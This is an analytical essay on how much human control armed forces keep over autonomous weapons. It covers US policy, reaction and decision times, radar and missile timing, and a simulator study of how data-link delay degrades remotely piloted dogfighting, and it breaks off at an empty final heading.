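# Human Supervision and Machine Speed in Military Autonomous Systems

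## Who decides when a weapon fires, and why time matters

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack a target without further help once a person has switched it on. Many more weapons do only part of this work, such as spotting an aircraft on radar or steering a missile through the final seconds of flight, and leave the rest to an operator. Armed forces that use either kind must decide how much of each engagement (one use of a weapon against one target, from detection to effect) a person should control. Computers react faster than people, which matters in kinds of fighting where a few seconds determine who survives, but a court can punish only people when a weapon hits the wrong target.

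In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, argued bluntly against waiting for a person to act. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual gathering of US officials, officers and defence executives, as the U.S. Air Force reported in *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. His reason was that a person takes longer to act than the AI does. He did not object to a person watching the machine, but he thought that a person who tried to intervene would lose too. By that reasoning, a supervisor who can stop the machine from firing is in no better position than one who has to order it to fire, at least when he intervenes.

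By July 2026 Kendall had left office and was more careful. He told a roundtable at the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, that the AI should decide whom to kill once it does that better than a person. "But you got to be confident of that," he added, according to Military Times.

Kendall's 2023 argument was about speed, while his 2026 argument was about the quality of the decision. A machine could easily decide faster than a person and still shoot at the wrong aircraft. To illustrate a machine that decides better, he described a rifle range with pop-up targets, where he found it "easy to imagine" a perfect AI. The example is weak because someone has already decided which shapes on the range count as targets. His suggestion for earning confidence is more useful. He wants intensive simulation that records what operators decide and whether their interventions were necessary, which would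 at least show how often the person improves the result.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person can be in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in a shot. An air-defence example with made-up but plausible numbers can illustrate all three positions. A missile battery guarding an airfield detects a cruise missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, so the missile will arrive in 80 seconds. If the battery has to launch its interceptor at least 30 seconds before then, it has 50 seconds to launch.

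With a human in the loop, the battery tracks the missile, calculates where to intercept it, and waits for the operator's approval before launching. An operator who is still unsure after 50 seconds, or who is busy with another screen, has in effect decided to let the missile through.

With a human on the loop, the battery selects the missile and launches on its own while the operator watches and can stop it. If the operator is distracted, the launch goes ahead. If the object on the radar is a friendly jet returning with a broken transponder, he has to notice before the interceptor reaches it, and the battery need not wait the full 50 seconds before firing.

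When a human is out of the loop, someone activates the battery, perhaps hours before it fires, and nobody can step in afterwards. The last human decisions are where to put it, what to load into its software and when to turn it on.

The radar, the interceptor and most of the software could be identical in all three cases. The main difference is what happens when the operator does nothing, so nobody can tell the human's role from the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company. The drones can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts that operator in the loop.

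Writers also disagree on the labels. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence as "out of the loop" on the ground that nobody can monitor and react at anything like the machine's pace, even though people may be able to override both. The Pentagon's categories depend on whether the operator has the means to intervene, and they are easier to apply. But the entry makes a reasonable point, close to Kendall's, that a right to stop the weapon is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it.

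### The OODA loop and the kill chain

Much military thinking about speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a theorist. Boyd described combat as a cycle of four activities, observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). He thought the most important was orienting, which means making sense of observations in light of training, experience and expectation. Each side runs its own cycle, and the side that finishes first changes the situation while the other is still working out a response to the old one. If this happens several times in a row, the slower side's actions no longer fit the situation.

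Speed in Boyd's sense is relative to an opponent's. A five-second pause for approval does no harm against an enemy who needs a minute to act, but it may be fatal against one who needs two seconds. Kendall's remark is an OODA argument that assumes the enemy has already taken its own people out of the loop.

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly count six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the airfield example, the radar finds an object, and the battery fixes its position, identifies it as a cruise missile, and tracks its path. Targeting means choosing what to shoot at and with which weapon, and getting permission. Engaging covers the interceptor's launch and flight, and assessing means checking whether it hit.

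AI can speed up most of these steps, though it can do little to shorten the interceptor's flight time. Software can search sensor data for objects, combine reports from several sensors into one track, suggest an identity, rank the threats, match them to weapons and check the result afterwards. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 but not published, predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

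The approval is the other step that stays slow. A person has to notice the request, read the screen, judge whether what it shows is right and respond. Better displays help a little, but people still read and judge at human speed. At the same 2023 forum, General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, described this division of labour as if it were a solution. In his account, algorithms fuse the data and analysts are free to make the decision, which only humans can do.

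Requiring a person to approve each attack can be a solution, but the pressure to shorten that step grows as the other steps get faster. If finding, tracking and preparing to attack a target takes ten minutes and approval takes 30 seconds, approval accounts for about 5 per cent of the total time, and there is little reason to shorten it. If software cuts the ten minutes to ten seconds, the same 30-second approval accounts for 75 per cent of the total, and anyone trying to save more time will look there first.

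Whether those 30 seconds are worth saving depends on the target. They probably make no difference against a parked lorry, but against the cruise missile they use up more than half of the time in which a launch would still help.

### Flying, choosing and releasing

The word "loop" also covers three separate jobs a person might do: flying, driving or steering the machine; choosing the target; and releasing the weapon, which commits it to an attack. A designer can automate any one of these and leave the others to people. Much confusion comes from using evidence about one job in an argument about another.

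Kendall has ridden in an F-16 fighter that an AI flew against an experienced human pilot, and he came away thinking the AI was already as good as the best pilots "at this at least". He was right to add that qualification, because he watched the AI only fly the aircraft, making hard turns and recovering quickly each time it reached its 10,000-foot minimum altitude. The flight is fairly good evidence that a person at the controls would be a handicap in that sort of contest. It provides almost no evidence about whether the AI could tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one, or whether a human pilot who left the flying to the AI but still decided when to fire would be too slow.

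Real systems split the three jobs between people and machines in several ways. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their own flight path after losing the radio link and detonate on impact without an operator. By contrast, a person did most of the flying for early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small US drone that destroys itself in the attack, and gave up control only for the final dive. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that the US Air Force is buying to fight alongside crewed fighters, are meant to fly themselves and leave the decision to fire to a human. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks them with no person doing any of the three jobs after launch.

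Time matters differently for flying, choosing a target and releasing a weapon. Flying needs corrections many times a second, so any delay makes control worse. Choosing a target may take long thought, but a person can sometimes do it minutes ahead. Releasing a weapon falls between the two because it is a single act but often has to happen at a particular moment.

### What US policy requires

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The rule they usually have in mind is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US Mission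 to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates.

Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Weapons with a human on the loop also meet this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Within that limit, the machine may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, guide the weapon in, and handle the "timing of when to fire". The distinction therefore depends on who chooses the target, and a weapon can still count as semi-autonomous when the machine controls its flight and the exact moment of release.

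It is less clear how broadly a group of targets can be defined. A particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies as a group, but a type of aircraft does not. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets.

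Autonomous weapons are allowed, but three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Three officials, including two from the first group, must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or ask for new instructions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

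The department exempts some weapons from the review, and these exemptions show where it already accepts that a person may be too slow. Supervised autonomous weapons need no senior approval if they attack objects rather than people to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". This exemption covers the automatic modes of missile-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis. Supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles are also exempt, which could matter for uncrewed jets.

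The 2023 revision did not loosen the department's policy. The phrase "human in the loop" is not in the 2023 text, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that it was never in the earlier policy either. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate such weapons, found that the revision kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision clarified the review process without adding major new limits on development.

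The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in September 2026, and whether the Pentagon met it is unconfirmed. The 2023 wording was still current when Trump issued the order, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not mention human judgment. It also calls for AI to be "controllable", and a human on the loop would satisfy its definition of that term, which is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

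Officials describe more human control than the policy requires. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The revised targeting doctrine also describes this as current practice, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The directive permits such systems, so the department could change its current practice without breaking its own rules.

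### What the person is there for

Kendall himself has said that removing the human might leave no one to blame. In Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who’s to blame?* (2024), he asked whether the user, the designer, the tester or somebody in the chain of command is responsible when a weapon does something unlawful, but he had no settled answer.

Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, is more worried about judgment. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009 in which radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He gave permission to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them, because they require reading the intent of people on a crowded street or mountainside, which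 he thinks computers cannot do.

The anecdote is mixed evidence, since the human in it had plenty of information and still got it wrong. Ramos's distinction between settings is more persuasive. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. Engagements there can also be very fast, so the case for removing the person may be strongest in these settings, where the person adds least. But airliners and friendly aircraft can share the sky, and the directive's list of causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys, which any competent air force will use.

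Kendall's original sentence did not distinguish between kinds of fights. To test it, we have to ask in which engagements waiting for human approval leads to defeat, and what is lost in those engagements when approval isn't required.

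## Where the seconds go in an engagement

Waiting for a person loses an engagement only when the wait lasts longer than the target allows. For human approval to arrive in time, an engagement has to meet this condition:

decision window ≥ sensing + link to the person + understanding + choosing + link back + weapon response

The decision window is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which acting still helps. For a battery defending an airfield, it opens when the incoming missile first comes within the radar's reach. It closes at the last point where destroying the missile would still protect the airfield. Six things have to fit inside it:

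- Sensing is the time the sensor and its software need to turn a first detection into a track (a position, course and speed) that is reliable enough to show somebody. Faster radars and better software shorten it.
- The link to the person carries the track to a screen. This takes almost no time if the operator sits in the same ship as the radar, and longer if a satellite relays the data to another continent. The next section gives measured delays.
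- Understanding means noticing the alert, working out what the object is and checking that the screen is right. Better displays help only up to a point, after which the only ways to go faster are to check less or to start earlier.
- Choosing means picking an option, usually yes or no, and pressing the button. It is already quick.
- The link back carries the answer to the weapon, with the same sort of delay as the link to the person.
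- Weapon response is everything between the command and its effect, including the interceptor's flight. A faster interceptor shortens it.

The airfield battery described earlier needed the last 30 of its 80 seconds for its interceptor. An analyst can subtract those 30 seconds from the window at the start or count them as weapon response, but counting them twice makes human approval look harder than it is. Adding up all six terms also slightly overstates the time needed, because some can overlap. For example, a computer can ready the interceptor while the operator is still reading.

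### How long people take

The simplest response a person can make to a screen is to press a button when something appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, timed 1,469 adults in New Zealand as they clicked a mouse when they saw a black-and-white bull's eye. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after a correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. Detecting the bull's eye took about 131 milliseconds, and moving a finger took most of the rest. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, was only about 20 milliseconds faster than the oldest, aged 59 to 65, so an air force would gain almost nothing by choosing young operators for their reflexes.

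Choosing between options takes longer. Hick's law, which the British psychologist William Hick published in 1952, relates the average time for a correct choice to the number of options:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for everything except the choice, and b is the extra time each doubling of the options adds. Suppose a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, which are plausible values for a practised person. Choosing between two options then takes 0.35 seconds and choosing among eight takes 0.65, so cutting a menu from eight options to two saves 0.3 seconds. Researchers disagree about how well the law carries over from the laboratory to real screens, but it suggests that saying yes or no takes well under a second once a person knows what they are looking at.

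Most of the human time therefore goes on understanding, for which there is no comparable formula. Some of the best evidence on how long people need to recover their awareness after looking away comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such cars and defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Across 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgent situations generally made drivers faster, and mentally demanding side tasks tended to slow them down.

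The slow drivers matter more than the average. Most drivers take over quickly, but a long tail need much more time, and Liang and colleagues warn that a car designed around the average would put them in danger. The same should hold for weapons. A window just long enough for the average operator will be too short for many others, or for a good operator who is tired after a bad night.

A quick response may also be a poor one. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time respond sooner but worse, often by overreacting. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments with similar results. Sanghavi and colleagues found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven, and Tan and Zhang found that drivers understood their situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. An operator who presses "approve" after two seconds may likewise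 meet the deadline without understanding much of the situation.

Drivers are only a rough stand-in for military operators. A driver may be watching a film when an alert comes, whereas a warship's crew is on watch and has trained for it. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes Commander Jeremy Robertson, who spoke to reporters in May 2024 when his destroyer came home from the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles. He said that detecting a missile and deciding how to engage it took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure that nobody was out on deck. The figure is his estimate from combat, and he did not split it between people and machines.

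Ballistic missiles are easy to recognise. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes a serving officer who would shoot at once at a missile coming out of Yemen. Drones worried him more because they behave like aircraft, which may be friendly. A former destroyer captain said that, for an unknown object, the officer in charge selects it on the radar display, looks at it, verifies what it is and then interrogates it again, because people and radar systems sometimes swap the labels of two objects on similar paths. He called this hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. The radar also shows streaks of clutter that look like something approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish, and a crew that has dismissed many of these might dismiss a real missile.

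The time a person needs depends heavily on how ambiguous the target is. A slow drone may take longer to identify than a fast missile, but it leaves the crew more time to do so.

### How long machines take

A radar pulse travels 28 kilometres and back in less than a fifth of a millisecond, about a thousandth of the time a person needs to click a mouse. A flight computer that updates 50 times a second, a plausible rate, makes about ten corrections during one human reaction.

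Search sensors are slower than this suggests, because they see each patch of sky only at intervals. One type of rotating naval radar turns 13.5 times a minute when searching and 27 times a minute in its defence mode, so it looks in any one direction every 4.4 or 2.2 seconds. If the software needs three looks before it declares a track, the third comes nearly nine seconds after the first in search mode. A radar that steers its beam electronically can look again much sooner. For early-warning satellites, *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) gives a scanning interval of ten seconds for older US models and assumes about one second for newer ones.

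Machines can react to data they already have far faster than people can, but getting the data can take seconds that the operator might otherwise have had.

### A missile coming over the horizon

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for most of the flight. The greatest distance at which the radar could detect one is roughly:

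radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly so that they reach a little past the visible horizon. If a radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile is at 5 metres, the horizon is about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one at 850 metres a second covers it in about 32.

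The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose that they need to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, and that their interceptor takes three seconds to launch and five to get there:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| From the horizon to 5 km away | 75 s | 27 s |
| Left after 8 s of weapon response | 67 s | 19 s |

The last row shows the total time left for sensing, understanding and choosing. Against the slower missile, a crew that needed 20 seconds, the top of Robertson's range, would have more than 45 to spare. The crew could probably ask for a second opinion, or fire again if the first interceptor missed. Against the faster missile, a crew that needed nine seconds would manage comfortably, but one that needed 20 would be a second late. Robertson's figures are for ballistic missiles, which come down from high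 altitude, so they are only a guide here. They suggest that a crew could approve fire against a single supersonic sea-skimmer in time, but with very little margin. Several missiles at once would be harder to handle, because each approval might have to wait for the one before it. A later section discusses this problem.

The crew could also gain time by detecting the missile from farther away. Doubling the height of the radar to 40 metres moves the horizon out to about 35 kilometres, which adds 25 seconds against the slower missile but only nine against the faster one. From an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 kilometres away, which would give the ship more than four and a half minutes even at 850 metres a second. This is the best case, since the aircraft's radar would have to pick the missile out from the waves at that distance and pass the track to the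 ship. Still, the right aircraft overhead could give a person more time to decide than any improvement to the operator's screen.

### Fighters at one mile and at eighty kilometres

If two fighters are one nautical mile (1,852 metres) apart and flying straight at each other at 250 metres a second each, they close at 500 metres a second and meet in 3.7 seconds. The time to act is shorter, because a weapon has to reach its target before they pass.

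A choice of about 0.35 seconds fits easily into the window. The 2.72 seconds that the average driver needs before first touching the controls leave about a second for everything else, and the more careful checks of a warship's crew don't fit at all. But the pilot in the cockpit has usually been watching the other aircraft for some time, so he already understands the situation when the window opens and only has to choose. Someone who was busy with another aircraft when the request to approve the shot arrived must first work out what is happening. Both are humans in the loop, yet only the pilot has much chance of making a real decision. If the request also has to cross a data link, every second of round-trip delay uses up more than a quarter of the window.

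Beyond visual range, the same two aircraft have much more time. Suppose one detects the other 120 kilometres away and both carry missiles with a useful range of 80 kilometres (again, illustrative numbers). They take 80 seconds to close the first 40 kilometres, and the pilot who made the detection can use this time to identify the other aircraft and get permission to fire. If he has permission by the time the range reaches 80 kilometres, getting it has not delayed his shot.

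If the answer comes ten seconds late, the aircraft are 5 kilometres closer and an opponent who fired on time has a missile ten seconds into its flight. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second would take about 64 seconds to reach an aircraft that kept flying towards it, so the late pilot can still fire back or turn away, but he has given up the first shot. The ship's crew either make the deadline or miss it, whereas the pilot's position worsens gradually with delay. It worsens only if his opponent was quicker, which was Boyd's point about speed being relative. Identification may take most of the 80 seconds, since a radar track at that distance doesn't always show whose aircraft it is.

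### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. People often cite them as the weapons that will leave no time for a human decision. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for a NATO-affiliated air-power centre, describes cycle times that "approach zero" when forces launch these weapons or defend against them. Cowen and Williams prefer that a person actively consent to each action, because this keeps operators alert, but they make an exception when the available time is close to zero.

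Most published times are much longer than that. Space Symposium 365's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* reports a 2017 finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that leaders might have as little as six minutes' warning of a hypersonic attack, about a quarter of what they would have for an intercontinental ballistic missile. In Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017), Richard Moore of RAND instead gives six minutes as the shortest time in which an engine-powered hypersonic cruise missile might reach its target. Warning time starts only when the defender detects the missile, so if that happens halfway through a six-minute flight, three minutes remain.

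Other hypersonic missiles are accelerated by a rocket and then glide for most of the flight. Tracy and Wright modelled one based on an experimental US glider and found that it would start gliding about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at 6.1 kilometres a second. At that speed, another 5,000 kilometres would bring the total flight time to nearly 24 minutes, and drag would make it longer. A ballistic missile launched on a flattened path by the same type of rocket would arrive sooner.

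How much of that time a defender can use depends on the defender's sensors. According to *Hypersonic Aircraft*, published by the Dubai International Air Chiefs Conference, ballistic warheads allow 20 to 30 minutes of warning, but surface radars would detect a glider far later because it flies low enough to stay below the horizon for longer. Tracy and Wright agree that these radars would detect a glider only in its last few hundred kilometres. But they calculate that US satellites could detect the rocket's launch and then the glider's heat for most of its flight, so they doubt that gliders meaningfully cut the time to respond. A country with such satellites might have more than 20 minutes, while one that relied on a radar with a range of 500 kilometres would have less than three minutes against a glider that had slowed to 3 kilometres a second.

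Tracy and Wright did not model cruise missiles or short flights, so their results don't contradict Moore. But even three minutes is several times what the Carney's crew needed. A national leader has more difficulty, because somebody has to find, wake and brief him before he can decide. For an operator who already has permission to defend a site, "near zero" is a much better description of two fighters at one mile than of most hypersonic attacks.

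### Faster machines and the human share

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing but can't shorten a human decision, so the person limits the speed of the whole cycle. The arithmetic is right, as the earlier example of the 30-second approval showed. But the article's main example comes from cyber defence, where a software fix has no flight time and human review can easily account for most of the delay. An interceptor also needs time to fly to its target, however fast the software is.

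The human share of an engagement can also rise without the person taking any longer. Suppose that the machine steps in a missile defence take 40 seconds, including the interceptor's flight, and the person takes 15, or 27 per cent of the 55-second total. Better software and a faster radar then cut the machine steps to 10 seconds. The total falls to 25 seconds and the human share rises to 60 per cent, which makes the person look like the problem. Yet the crew now has time, which it lacked before the upgrade, to approve a shot at the supersonic missile in the example above and hit it within 27 seconds of its crossing the horizon.

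Against a threat with a fixed arrival time, then, faster machines make human approval easier. With the slower missile, both versions of the system finish inside the 75-second window, so removing the person would gain nothing except perhaps time for another shot. The Cipher Brief's article accepts something close to this when it limits its argument to decisions in which the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome.

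Human delay matters more when an opponent is also trying to shoot first. If both air forces cut their machine steps to a second or two, a side that still waits 15 seconds for human approval will usually shoot second, unless it got the approval in advance. Some engagements also allow less time than the human steps alone require. A supervisor who needs five seconds to understand the situation can't approve a shot in the 3.7 seconds before two fighters meet, even if the machine steps take no time.

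## Control-link delay and the remotely piloted dogfight

A supervisor on another continent has even less of those 3.7 seconds to decide, because his view of the fight and his answer both have to cross a data link. This delay affects him only once per shot, but it affects every stick movement of a pilot flying the aircraft through the same link.

The US Air Force's best-known remotely piloted aircraft, the MQ-9 Reaper, is slow and built for surveillance and ground attack. The few times American aircraft of this kind fought crewed enemy fighters, the fighters won. In *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*, Thirtyacre (2021), a retired US Air Force colonel, expected faster successors to reach combat under remote control before AI could fly them. That order now looks doubtful, since the Collaborative Combat Aircraft are meant to fly themselves, but his results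 help explain why. He put fighter pilots in a simulator and measured how much control-link delay worsened their performance.

### From the pilot's stick to the aircraft

When a Reaper flies within sight of a ground antenna, the radio link adds almost no delay. But crews fly most of its combat missions from thousands of miles away, so the pilot's commands travel through ground networks to an uplink station, up to a satellite, sometimes across to a second satellite, and down to the aircraft. Video and instrument readings return by the same route.

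A satellite in geostationary orbit is 35,786 kilometres above the equator. A radio signal takes 0.119 seconds to reach it and the same again to come down, so each one-way transmission takes at least 0.24 seconds. The command and the returning video each make this trip, so the pilot can't see the result of a command in less than 0.48 seconds, however good the equipment is. Encryption, video compression, error correction and the ground networks add further delay.

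Thirtyacre's 2022 article on the same research, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives a typical one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds. The satellite hop alone takes up all but about a hundredth of a second of the lower figure, so delays on most real links are probably well above it. The evidence for the range is also thin. It comes from a 2005 Dutch study, which calculated a maximum of 1.672 seconds without any transatlantic leg, and from an MQ-9 pilot, who gave two estimates of the longest delay, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. Thirtyacre treats the Dutch maximum and the pilot's 2.0 seconds as round-trip figures.

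The US military's handbook on the handling of piloted aircraft allows a delay of less than 0.1 seconds between the pilot's input and the aircraft's response for its best rating, and less than 0.25 seconds for its worst. The delay over a geostationary link is nearly twice the limit for the worst rating, not counting delay from the equipment.

### Two delays or three

Engineers usually count the delay in remote control as a round trip, or 2t if t is the one-way delay. Thirtyacre argues that against a manoeuvring enemy the figure should be 3t. Leaving out the pilot's own reaction time and the aircraft's response, the sequence runs like this:

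- At time 0, the enemy starts a hard turn.
- At t, the pilot sees the turn on his screen and moves the stick.
- At 2t, the command reaches his aircraft, which starts to turn.
- At 3t, he sees his own aircraft turning and can judge whether he turned it by the right amount.

A pilot can ignore the first of these delays when steering around a hill, but not when fighting another aircraft, which will have moved by the time the camera image reaches him. With one-way delays of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, the pilot sees the result of his countermove 0.75 to 3 seconds after the enemy's move. In that time, two fighters closing at 500 metres a second, a speed Thirtyacre calls common, get 375 to 1,500 metres closer. A fighter can attack with a gun or a missile from about 500 to 1,500 metres behind an enemy.

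The argument applies more to steering than to firing. If the pilot only has to release a missile, the aircraft fires at 2t, and the third delay affects only when the pilot sees the result. On the same links, remote control would therefore delay the release once, by 0.5 to 2 seconds. That delay is serious at one mile but trivial beyond visual range, where the earlier example left 80 seconds for identification and permission.

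Nor is the whole 1,500 metres an error, because a pilot who knows the closing speed can allow for most of it. He can't allow for a turn that the enemy hasn't started yet. For short times, such a turn takes the enemy off the expected path by roughly:

distance off the path ≈ ½ × acceleration × time²

In a turn at seven times the force of gravity (about 69 metres per second squared), the enemy would be about 19 metres off after 0.75 seconds and about 310 metres off after 3 seconds. The error grows with the square of the delay, so four times the delay produces sixteen times the error.

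### Twenty-nine pilots in a simulator

In October and November 2020, 29 active-duty fighter pilots from F-15, F-16, F-22 and F-35 units wore virtual-reality headsets and fought a computer-controlled enemy one against one. After ten minutes' practice, each pilot flew 12 engagements, 348 in all. Software between the controls and the simulator delayed every input by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 seconds. These are round-trip figures, because Thirtyacre applied the delay for both directions to the pilot's inputs.

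Each pilot flew with each delay twice. In the high-speed engagements, the two aircraft started 3.5 nautical miles apart and flew toward each other at 450 knots. In the low-speed engagements, they started side by side at 250 knots. Thirtyacre varied the order of the delays so that practice and tiredness would not favour any one delay.

The pilots had no weapons to fire, so Thirtyacre scored their position. His combat score combines two angles: how far the pilot's nose points away from the enemy, and how far the enemy's nose points away from the pilot. A pilot directly behind the enemy and pointing at it (0 and 180 degrees) scores +1, while a pilot directly in front, with the enemy pointing at him (180 and 0 degrees), scores −1. A score near zero means neither side has a clear advantage. Thirtyacre took the score three times near the end of each engagement, 15 seconds apart, and averaged the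 results.

| Round-trip delay | Mean score, high-speed start | Mean score, low-speed start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.539 | 0.659 |
| 0.25 s | 0.491 | 0.616 |
| 0.5 s | 0.387 | 0.568 |
| 0.75 s | 0.314 | 0.453 |
| 1.0 s | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| 1.25 s | 0.133 | 0.189 |

These averages cover 28 pilots. Thirtyacre excluded a 29th, who had lost sight of the enemy in several engagements and sometimes hit the ground. If long delays contributed to those crashes, excluding him makes the delay look slightly less harmful than it was.

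At the longest delay, the pilots lost more than 70 per cent of their score from either start. At 0.25 seconds, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance, and the pilots often didn't notice the delay. Thirtyacre concludes that 0.25 seconds is acceptable, but a geostationary satellite link can't be that fast because the round trip takes at least 0.48 seconds.

The low-speed scores fall with each increase in delay. The high-speed scores level off between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds, with no significant difference among the three delays, and then drop sharply at 1.25 seconds. Thirtyacre attributes the difference to which way the aircraft turned after passing each other. In the high-speed fights they mostly turned in the same direction, each flying its own circle. The pilot could hold one steady turn and only tighten or loosen it, so the delay had little effect. In the low-speed fights they turned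 in opposite directions and shared one circle. The pilot had to keep rolling the aircraft to change direction, and he felt the delay each time.

Thirtyacre based this on watching the fights and replaying the recordings, and he did not test it separately. It is plausible, and he recommends the two-circle fight to any pilot with a delay of more than 0.25 seconds. His claim that half a second does no significant harm in a fast fight is weaker. At that delay, the average score fell by 0.152 in the fast fights and by 0.091 in the slow ones, yet only the smaller drop was significant. Scores in the fast fights varied more, so the test could not rule out chance. The results at a 1.0-second delay are better evidence for his advice, because scores fell by 0.197 in the fast fights and 0.351 in the slow ones.

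### How pilots lost control

With short delays, pilots mainly had trouble with rolling. A fighter turns in the direction its wings pull it, so pilots roll until that pull (the lift vector) points where they want to go. The pilots knew where to point the lift vector but stopped the roll too early or too late, and with longer delays they sometimes pointed it the opposite way. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also lost control of their speed because the throttle and air brakes responded late. Some went too fast and turned too wide, while others ran out of speed halfway through a manoeuvre.

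Thirtyacre had planned to test delays of up to 2 seconds. But in a trial run with three experienced fighter pilots, delays of 1.5 seconds or more caused violent oscillations. The pilot would make a correction, see no response and add more, then have to reverse both corrections when they took effect. Several of these flights crashed into the ground, so Thirtyacre capped the experiment at 1.25 seconds. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) also traces over-correction by robot operators to accumulated delay.

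A round trip of 1.5 seconds is 0.75 seconds one way, which is within the range Thirtyacre reports for real links. The slower links now in use would therefore probably make it impossible to fly a dogfight by hand. The US Navy had already looked for the delay at which manual control fails during landings. Milliman reports in *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing* that Navy engineers crashed hundreds of simulated Pioneer and Predator drones.

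Operators of slow robots cope with long delays by making one move, waiting to see the result, and then making the next, but pilots in a dogfight have no time for this. Thirtyacre saw pilots focus mostly on getting their own aircraft to carry out maneuvers they had already chosen, and only occasionally check what the enemy was doing. In Boyd's terms, the delay kept them from observing, even though their view of the enemy was up to date.

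### What the scores can support

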